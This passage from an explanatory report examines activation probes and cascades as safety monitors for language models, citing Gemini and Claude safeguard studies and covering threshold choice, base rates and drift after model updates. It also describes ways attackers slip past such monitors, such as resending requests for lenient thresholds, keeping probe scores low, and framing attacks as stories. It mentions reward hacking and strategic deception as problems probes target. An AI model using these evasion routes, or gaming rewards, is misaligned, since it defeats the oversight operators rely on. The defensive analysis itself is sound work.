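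Researchers often can't say with confidence which answers are deceptive, and better probes would not solve that problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses mainly on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. A model that lies because it was instructed to may only be playing a role, so many of the tests above, and the deceptive marketing that GAVEL detected, may not involve strategic deception.

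A prompt can also change what a model represents as true. Suppose the assistant normally dates the novel to 1963, but tells a customer 1999 because the bookshop's catalogue lists the year of a new edition. A researcher who compared the two answers might wrongly label the second a lie if the assistant had accepted the catalogue's date. A probe that did not flag the answer would then be correct.

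## How are probes combined with slower checks?

Developers usually combine a probe with a slower check in a cascade. The probe scores every exchange, and a model judge or text classifier examines only the cases where the probe's score is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 method by Viola and Jones for detecting objects in images, in which the first step used little computation to reject most of the regions that contained no object.

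### A cascade with two thresholds

A cascade can use a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂. If the probe's score is *s*, the software applies this rule:

- If *s* ≤ τ₁, permit the exchange.
- If τ₁ < *s* < τ₂, send it to the judge and use the judge's verdict.
- If *s* ≥ τ₂, raise an alarm.

In the table of ten exchanges with the recruiting assistant, the imaginary probe made two mistakes at a threshold of 0.50. It missed the tips on tax deductions (0.35) and flagged the harmless question about salary (0.66). Suppose a model judge makes only one mistake on the same exchanges, flagging the list of documents to upload (probe score 0.30) because the list includes a tax form.

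A cascade with thresholds of 0.33 and 0.70 permits the four lowest-scoring exchanges, raises an alarm for the two highest, and sends the other four to the judge, which gets them all right. The judge never receives the list of documents because the probe correctly permits it. The cascade therefore makes no mistakes, although the probe and the judge each make some when used alone.

If *p* is the cost of the probe, *j* the cost of the judge and *f* the fraction of cases sent on, the average cost per exchange is

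*C* = *p* + *f* × *j*

Suppose the judge uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the probe uses 0.0001. If the probe sends 8% of exchanges to the judge, the average is 0.0001 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.0801 units, about a twelfth of the compute needed to run the judge every time. On a service with a million exchanges a day, the judge would run 80,000 times. The judge accounts for nearly all the remaining compute, so the operator can save more only by sending it fewer exchanges or using a judge that needs less compute. If the first check were a text classifier that used a third as much compute as the judge, the average would be 0.41 units, mostly from the classifier.

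### When only flagged cases go further

In a simpler cascade with one threshold, the software permits everything that scores below it and sends everything above it to the second check, which makes the final decision. The operator can set this threshold low because an alarm from the probe only triggers the second check.

The second check can't catch violations that the probe misses. If the probe flags 95% of violations and the second check catches 90% of those, together they catch 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Out of 1,000 violations, the probe misses 50 and the second check misses another 95. Even a perfect second check couldn't raise the total above 95%.

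A second threshold can reduce this loss. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 violations score above the upper threshold, 350 fall between the two, and 50 fall below the lower one. If the judge catches 90% of the middle group, the cascade catches 600 + 315 = 915 violations. The true figure might be lower, because violations in the middle group are probably harder to judge than clear ones. The judge also can no longer correct false alarms above the upper threshold.

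### Choosing the thresholds

An operator could pick a threshold as usual and send the judge every case that scores within a fixed distance of it. Kramár and colleagues use a more flexible method that sets the upper and lower thresholds separately. It starts by sending every validation case to the judge, then calculates what would happen if the probe decided the highest- or lowest-scoring cases instead.

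If the probe permits the *k* lowest-scoring cases, the change in error is

*L*(*k*) = Σᵢ (loss if the probe permits case *i* − loss from the judge's verdict on case *i*)

where the sum covers those *k* cases. The loss is zero for a correct decision and otherwise depends on the kind of mistake, since false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. A similar sum, *R*(*k*), gives the change if the probe raises an alarm for the *k* highest-scoring cases.

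With the recruiting assistant, permitting the three lowest-scoring exchanges changes nothing, because the probe and the judge are both right about them. Letting the probe also handle the fourth, the list of documents, removes the judge's only mistake, so *L*(4) is −1 if every mistake counts as 1. The fifth is a violation that only the judge gets right, so *L*(5) goes back up to 0. Sending more cases to the judge can therefore make a cascade worse as well as more expensive.

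The probe's decisions at one end of the score range don't affect those at the other, so the software can add the two sums. It repeatedly assigns the probe whichever group of cases adds the least error per judge call saved. This produces a series of threshold pairs, ordered from the most judge calls to the fewest.

If a budget falls between two of these threshold pairs, the software can choose between them at random for each request, in proportions that meet the budget on average. Kramár and colleagues show that the cascade with the lowest error never needs this randomness. They also warn that the randomness could help attackers, who could resend a request until it got the more lenient thresholds.

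### Results for the Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. By Google's own figures, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%), and it cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash.

The improvement comes from using Flash where the probe is uncertain and keeping the probe's verdict where its score is extreme. If the software had instead sent a random 8% of requests to Flash, the expected error would have been 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04%, or 2.59%, hardly better than the 2.64% for the probe alone.

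The error bars are wide, and most of the combinations overlap. Most of the uncertainty about the cascade comes from the probe, since another set of training runs could have produced a better or worse one. The researchers also found the best point on the cost curve using the test data, so it may look slightly better than it would on new requests. They don't consider this a serious problem because they varied only one setting. The result is good evidence that a cascade can come close to the judge's accuracy for much less money, but weaker evidence that it is more accurate than the judge.

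The size of the saving is also hard to reconstruct. Kramár and colleagues give the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all requests cost the same to judge, these shares would reduce the cost to about a twelfth or a thirty-third, not a fiftieth. The difference may be because the requests sent to Flash were shorter than average. The test data included inputs of around 900,000 tokens, which cost far more to judge than a short question. If an operator's requests are all of similar length, the cost should fall in proportion to the share sent to the slower check.

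Cascades that used the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge did worse than cascades with Flash at every cost, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning text. Pro had missed more attacks than Flash when used alone, so adding it to the cascade mostly led to worse verdicts on the difficult cases. The cheaper Flash Lite also worked better with the probe than without it.

The cascade can still miss attacks that the probe scores as clearly harmless. When attacks were rewritten as stories, the selected probe alone missed about twice as many as Flash did. Flash can help only with stories that score between the two thresholds, because the software permits lower-scoring ones without sending them to Flash. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

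### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham and colleagues built their final system to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores each exchange, both request and response, while the model writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5.

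The classifier doesn't replace the probe's verdict. The software combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the threshold for refusing is 0 and the probe gives an exchange a score of +2. If the classifier gives it −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the conversation continues. If the classifier gives it −1, the final score is +0.65, and the software refuses. The classifier alone would have permitted the exchange, but its score was too close to the threshold to outweigh the probe's.

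Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment on production traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, software normally scores real exchanges without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, which would be refused if the system acted on its results. Some of the flagged exchanges may be real violations, so 0.05% is not a false positive rate.

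The table compares the system with its predecessors, using Anthropic's own figures. Compute includes only what the safeguards use, and is shown relative to the oldest arrangement, which is set to 100.

| System | Compute | Serious failures per million test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and responses | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
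| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the final system flags much less traffic than the 0.38% Anthropic reported in 2025 for its original classifiers. Most of that improvement came before the probe was added, since their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. The measurements come from different periods, so small differences may not mean much.

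The reduction in compute is clearer, with the final system using about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the earlier cascade. A simple calculation reproduces the second figure. In the earlier cascade, the first text classifier used about a third as much compute per run as the second and processed all traffic, while the second processed about 10%. If one run of the second classifier uses 1 unit, the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. Replacing the first stage with a probe that uses almost no compute, and sending 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of 10%, reduces the average to about 0.055 units, an eighth of 0.43.

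The probe accounts for only part of the 40-fold reduction, though. When Anthropic replaced the single exchange classifier with the earlier cascade, the cascade's second stage used a newer classifier that needed only a third as much compute as the single exchange classifier, partly because of more efficient software.

Anthropic also paid people to attack the final system, offering up to $35,000. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight forbidden questions.

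One failure in 198,000 attempts is not enough evidence to show that the final system is harder to break than the earlier cascade. If the final system's true rate were also 8.8 failures per million queries, and failures were independent, testers would find at most one failure about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate of 18.7 per million, this would happen about 12% of the time. It is safer to conclude that Anthropic made the safeguards use much less compute, with no sign that they became weaker.

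When paid testers find no method that works on all eight questions, that result needs caution. They found none against the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

During development and testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could let attacks through, however accurate the classifiers were. A cascade has more places for such bugs than a single check, because the software has to pass the right conversation to the second stage and act on the result. The researchers recommend testing the complete system.

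### Why the errors have to differ

A second check can correct the first one's mistakes only if it is a different check, since repeating the same one would just add computation. The benefit also depends on how the operator combines the two results.

Suppose a probe catches 95% of violations and a judge catches 90%. If the software raises an alarm when either check does, the combined recall is at least 95%. It stays at 95% if the judge catches nothing that the probe misses, and reaches 100% if the judge catches everything the probe misses. But false alarms add up too, so an operator may have to raise both thresholds and lose some of the added recall.

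If the software instead requires both checks to flag an exchange, recall falls when they miss different violations. Combined recall is at best 90%, when the judge also misses every violation the probe misses, and at worst 85%, when the judge catches all of them. Requiring agreement removes false alarms, and it removes the most when the two checks raise them on different exchanges.

Averaging the scores allows a strong signal from one check to outweigh a weak one from the other. Suppose each check's scores vary around an average of 0 for permitted exchanges and 3 for forbidden ones, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the averaged score is

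√((1 + ρ)/2)

With a correlation of 1, the average varies as much as either score does. With a correlation of 0, the average's standard deviation falls to 0.71, so the average scores of permitted and forbidden exchanges overlap less. The table shows the recall at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms. Either check alone would have a recall of 75%.

| Correlation between errors | Recall with averaged scores |
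|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0 | 97% |

In tests on about 7,000 attempts to get dangerous information, Cunningham and colleagues compared how different checks ranked the same exchanges. The probe's rankings were less similar to the Haiku classifier's than a smaller text classifier's were. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, even though the smaller text classifier costs far more to run than a probe.

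The researchers trained the probe and the text classifiers on examples from the same source, so different training data probably doesn't explain the disagreement. They suggest that the probe uses signals in the activations that the text classifiers don't pick up.

The weights for each pair were chosen using the test results, which could exaggerate the benefit of combining. Any exaggeration is probably small for the probe and the Haiku classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones.

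In the same tests, a cascade of a probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than the classifier did alone, with a hundredth of the compute. The saving is smaller in production, where sending 5.5% of traffic to the classifier uses about an eighteenth of the compute of sending all of it.

In the cascade, averaging helps only with exchanges that the probe sends to the classifier. If a new disguise keeps the probe's score below the first threshold throughout the answer, the classifier never receives the exchange, even one it would easily have recognised as a violation. An attacker who can reliably evade the probe therefore doesn't need to evade the classifier. Running both checks on everything would close this gap but lose nearly all of the saving.

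### Other companies' systems

Anthropic has continued to use probes since these tests. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, an article about the start-up Goodfire, that Anthropic uses them to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for a different problem, reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire claims that its probes can detect this efficiently, in real time and at scale, but this is the company's assessment of its own work. Goodfire has also had a service on Baseten, a platform for running AI models, since October 2026. News reports give different figures for that service, so they are a poor basis for judging how well it works.

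According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also used cascades in its 2025 safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The first stage had a simpler job than Anthropic's because a fast classifier decided only whether the content concerned a sensitive topic such as biology. A second check, which used more compute, then examined any content on such a topic.

The same division of work could suit a probe. Probes did poorly on Schwarz's matched pairs of similar requests, but recognising a topic should be easier. A bank could train a probe to recognise any discussion of card fraud and have a judge decide whether the customer wants to avoid fraud or commit it. This would work well as long as few customers ask about fraud. If a tenth of them did, the judge would read at least a tenth of the bank's traffic, and almost all of those questions would be permitted.

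## When is a probe's score good enough to act on?

A probe's score is good enough to act on if the flags based on it are correct often enough to justify the action taken. That depends on the threshold, how common violations are, and how much harm a false alarm does. AUROC doesn't account for any of these, because it measures only how well the probe ranks violations above non-violations.

### When violations are rare

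Suppose the recruiting assistant handles a million exchanges a day, and one in 10,000 contains forbidden tax advice. A probe with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 80 of the 100 violations. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 80 of its roughly 1,080 alarms, or about 7%, are real.

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. If π is the share of exchanges that break the policy, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

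precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

The table gives the precision of two probes that both have 80% recall.

| Share of exchanges that break the policy | Precision, 0.1% false positives | Precision, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 89% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8% | 0.08% |

Each probe's AUROC would be the same in every row. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes the same point about tools that predict violence. When a tool has an AUROC of about 0.70, roughly 70% of its warnings are correct if half the people it assesses become violent, but only about 10% are correct if 3% of them do.

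Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) that false alarms are the limiting factor for software that detects break-ins to computer systems. The same is true of the recruiting assistant's probe. Raising its recall from 80% to 100% would increase precision only from 7% to 9%, while halving its false positive rate would increase it to 14%. For half of the alarms to be real, the probe could flag at most one in 12,500 permitted exchanges.

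Published precision figures therefore depend on how common researchers assume violations are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, assumes a rate of 8%. It calls a monitor informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of harmful cases and at least 70% of its alarms are real. At that rate, a monitor that barely met both conditions would wrongly flag 2.8% of harmless cases. If one case in 10,000 were harmful, only about 0.3% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

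A detector's precision also depends on how difficult the permitted cases are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. If 2% of an agent's runs were attacks, the detector would raise 12.2 false alarms for every correct one on the mixed test set. Its precision would be 11.7% if all the permitted runs were ordinary, but 3.9% if they were all difficult. If only 0.1% of runs were attacks, precision on the mixed test set would fall to 0.4%.

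Whether a precision of 7% is too low depends on what the operator does with the alarms. If *p* is the precision, *b* the harm prevented by stopping a violation and *c* the harm done by stopping a permitted exchange, then stopping every exchange that raises an alarm is worthwhile if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

In the example, *b* would have to be more than 12.5 times *c*. That seems unlikely for tax advice, but easily true for instructions to build a weapon. If an alarm only triggers a second check, *c* is small and 1,080 alarms out of a million exchanges are no trouble. If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes 36 hours of work a day.

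Counting alarms can also be a misleading way to measure how often people break the policy. In the example, 0.108% of exchanges raise an alarm, almost 11 times the true rate of violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which uses language models to label content, explains that when violations are rare, false positives affect such estimates much more than missed violations do. If the false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, the number of alarms would grow by almost a fifth, and the operator might wrongly conclude that users had started asking for more tax advice.

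### Why a good ranking can fail at the threshold

Even when violations are common, a probe with a high AUROC may catch few of them. If every forbidden exchange scores higher than exactly 94% of permitted ones, the AUROC is 0.94. The probe then catches every violation at a threshold that allows 7% false alarms, but none at a threshold that allows 5%.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found a very similar case in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested a detector that compares a request's activations with those of reference prompts. Its AUROC was 0.942 for one kind of jailbreak on a Llama-2 model. It caught 11% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

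Their linear probe had a similar problem. Across twelve kinds of jailbreak, its average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.95, depending on the model. With thresholds meant to allow 1% false alarms, its average recall was only 19% to 42%.

A change that lowers AUROC can make a probe more useful. Gao trained a probe to predict refusals using a method that counted only the part of the ranking with few false alarms. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant for 10% false alarms, recall rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell. This is weak evidence for the training method, because Gao had already seen the test results and because a version designed for 5% false alarms reduced recall from 72% to 57%. But it does show that the probe with the highest AUROC may not be the best one to use. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) recommends checking recall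 at a low false alarm rate, such as 1%, where monitoring is costly.

### False alarms add up over a task

An AI agent that books a candidate's interviews might read a calendar, write several emails and update a database. If a probe checks every step, a single false alarm can stop the whole task. If each check has a false positive rate *p* and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

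1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* checks pass. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm grows quickly with *n*.

| Checks in one permitted task | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

Checks within a task are often not independent, so an operator can't work out how many tasks a probe will interrupt from its rate per check alone. Suppose a probe flags 5% of checks and each task has ten checks. If the same unusual job title set off the probe at every step, all ten flags would fall in the same task, and the probe would interrupt 5% of tasks. If no task had more than one flag, it would interrupt 50%.

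The remedy is to measure false alarms per task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) does something similar for text, counting a false alarm if a monitor flags a safe sequence at any step. An operator can run the probe on permitted tasks, record the highest score in each one, and use these scores to choose a threshold. To keep the false-alarm rate per task at 5% over ten independent checks, the threshold can allow a rate of only about 0.5% per check.

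### How many permitted cases a threshold needs

To limit false alarms, an operator runs the probe on some permitted cases and sets a threshold that few or none of their scores exceed. If the operator tests too few cases, the low false-alarm rate may be due to chance.

Suppose the operator collects *m* independent permitted cases and uses the highest score among them as the threshold. Let α be the largest acceptable false positive rate. The threshold is too low only if all *m* cases happened to miss the top-scoring share α of permitted traffic. The chance of this is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep it at or below δ, the operator needs

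*m* ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. This is the same calculation as for a run of tests without a failure, and it gives these minimums:

| Limit on false alarms | Permitted cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one exchange in 10,000 breaks the policy and a probe catches 80% of those violations, its false positive rate must be at most 0.008% for half of its alarms to be real. Confirming such a rate would require testing the probe on about 37,400 permitted exchanges.

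If an operator has only the minimum number of cases, a single odd case can make the threshold far too strict. With more cases, the operator can ignore a few of the highest scores. For example, with 100 cases and a limit of 5%, Gao's method uses the second-highest score. If the operator used the fifth-highest instead, only four of the 100 cases would exceed the threshold, but the true rate would be above 5% about 44% of the time.

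The formula doesn't guarantee any level of recall. It assumes that the cases come from the same kind of traffic the probe will be used on and that they are independent, so twenty steps of one task count as one case.

### Gao's audit of four settings

Gao applied these requirements to probes in four settings. In each, he chose thresholds using one group of cases, with false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%, and measured the results on another group.

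Three of the settings come from his comparison of probes with text-based checks: high-stakes conversations, refusals by a small Llama model, and malicious instructions to an AI agent (tested in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks). In the fourth, ST-WebAgentBench, the probes had to predict whether an agent using customer-management software in a browser would fail its task.

The table shows results for probes used without any text-based check. One AgentDojo probe uses the activation of the last token, and the other uses the average activation over the whole request.

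| Setting | Permitted cases for the threshold | AUROC | Recall / false alarms at the 5% limit | Recall / false alarms at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.94 | 50% / 1.0% | 65% / 2.0% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.93 | 72% / 1.8% | 78% / 8.7% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.80 | 5% / 0% | 53% / 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, average | 100 | 0.92 | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

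The AgentDojo probe that used the average had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% false-alarm limit. Part of the reason is that Gao had the agent attempt each case ten times. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranked single attempts, but the threshold had to be stricter to limit false alarms across all ten. An operator whose agent attempts each task once could use a lower threshold and might catch more unsafe cases.

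The thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced them in 18.7% of cases for the last-token probe, and in 20.0% for both the text-based check and the two combined. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold, the probe would have had less than a 0.2% chance of so many false alarms. The two groups had different user tasks, which was apparently enough to make the threshold unreliable.

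AgentDojo's pooled figures also don't show how results differ between kinds of task. At the 5% limit, every attack that the probes or the text-based check caught was in the simulated Slack workspace. An operator using these probes for email or banking would have no evidence that they catch attacks there.

In ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had only 23 independent permitted cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit on false alarms, so he set no threshold. The test data contained 2,237 browser actions, but they came from only 173 runs, many of them variants of the same task. Without a threshold, a probe flags nothing and so raises no false alarms, which Gao rightly doesn't count as a success.

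Probes did help in the settings without agents. For high-stakes conversations, adding a probe to a check based on word features gave a clear gain at the 5% false positive limit. At the 10% limit, the gain was about 8 percentage points and could be due to chance. At the 5% limit, the combined check's actual false positive rate was only 0.7%. With 69 permitted cases, Gao had to use the highest score as the threshold, so a larger set might have allowed a lower threshold and higher recall.

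For refusals, about a fifth of the test requests had also appeared in the training data, which could have inflated the probe's score. When Gao left them out, the probe still caught 71% of refusals at the 5% limit, compared with 62% for the text-based check, so the probe's advantage doesn't come from repeated requests.

None of the probes met the standard Gao had set in advance, which was 80% recall at both limits. He acknowledges that 80% is not a universal requirement, and a probe with lower recall could still be useful in a cascade.

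The audit has other limits. Gao had seen earlier results for high-stakes conversations and refusals before analysing them, so he planned only the two agent tests entirely in advance. Both had fewer cases than planned and used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. AgentDojo included one kind of attack. Gao didn't measure the burden of reviewing an alarm or blocking an action, so the audit can't show which probes would be worth using. He also didn't choose the four settings at random, so their results can't show how often probes fail in general.

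### New kinds of traffic

A threshold can fail when people start using a system differently, or when developers set it on prompts unlike those users write. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training language models. They then applied those thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, which come from real chatbot users.

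The linear probe's false positive rate was 12% to 20% on ToxicChat and 15% to 26% on WildChat, depending on the model. With only 200 prompts, chance alone could have produced a rate of up to about 9%. The probe's training data also included other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so the probe gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts. An operator who chooses a threshold using permitted examples from the same source as the training data could set it too low for the same reason.

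Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead of Dolly brought false alarms close to 5%, but it also lowered recall. On Llama-2, average recall across jailbreak types fell from 95% to 71%. On Vicuna, it fell from 77% to 40%. Recall had been higher with the Dolly thresholds partly because they flagged more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly. The best source of permitted cases is therefore the operator's own traffic. If violations are rare, nearly all traffic is permitted, so the operator can use the share of exchanges that raise an alarm as an estimate of the false positive rate, without labelling anything. With one violation in 10,000 exchanges, this estimate is at most 0.01 percentage points too high. But this method can't measure recall, and it won't work if a large share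 of users try to break the policy.

### Updated models

A new version of the language model can shift a probe's scores without changing how they rank requests. Suppose the scores of permitted requests follow a normal distribution and the probe wrongly flags 1% of these requests at the chosen threshold. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the probe wrongly flags 9%. If the update lowers every score by the same amount, the probe wrongly flags only 0.04% but misses many more violations.

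Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate, and applied both unchanged to a later version of each model. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

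| Update | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, from base model to chat model | 1.0% → 15.1% | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, from version 0.1 to 0.2 | about 1% → less than 0.1% | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The larger false positive rates came mostly from turning a base model into a chat model, a bigger change than most operators would make to a working assistant. In the half of the study that mainly covered updates to models already trained as assistants, the rate doubled or halved in three of nine comparisons. The two halves also used different prompt formats, which may explain part of the difference.

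Duan's earlier study of outdated probes measured mainly AUROC, so it could not detect a shift like this. In a small test, updates lowered AUROC by 0.08 for probes on responses and by 0.03 for probes on requests, so an operator who checks responses may have more to repair. Duan's method of realigning the activations restored the ranking. But when Shire and Kim tried two versions of it, the false positive rate often remained far from its target, so an operator who uses the method still has to test the threshold.

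A simpler repair is to run the stored permitted prompts through the new model and use their new scores to reset the threshold. This requires no new labels, and in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested it, it brought the false positive rate to within 2% of its target (between 0.98% and 1.02% for a 1% target). Recall doesn't always recover. After the first update in the table, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful requests, compared with 40% before. The operator has to keep the prompts themselves, because their old scores can't be used to set the new threshold, and protect them from tampering. The operator also needs some labelled forbidden requests to confirm that the new recall is acceptable.

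People can also deliberately evade probes, so a threshold that works on ordinary traffic and known attacks may not work against someone who adapts to it.
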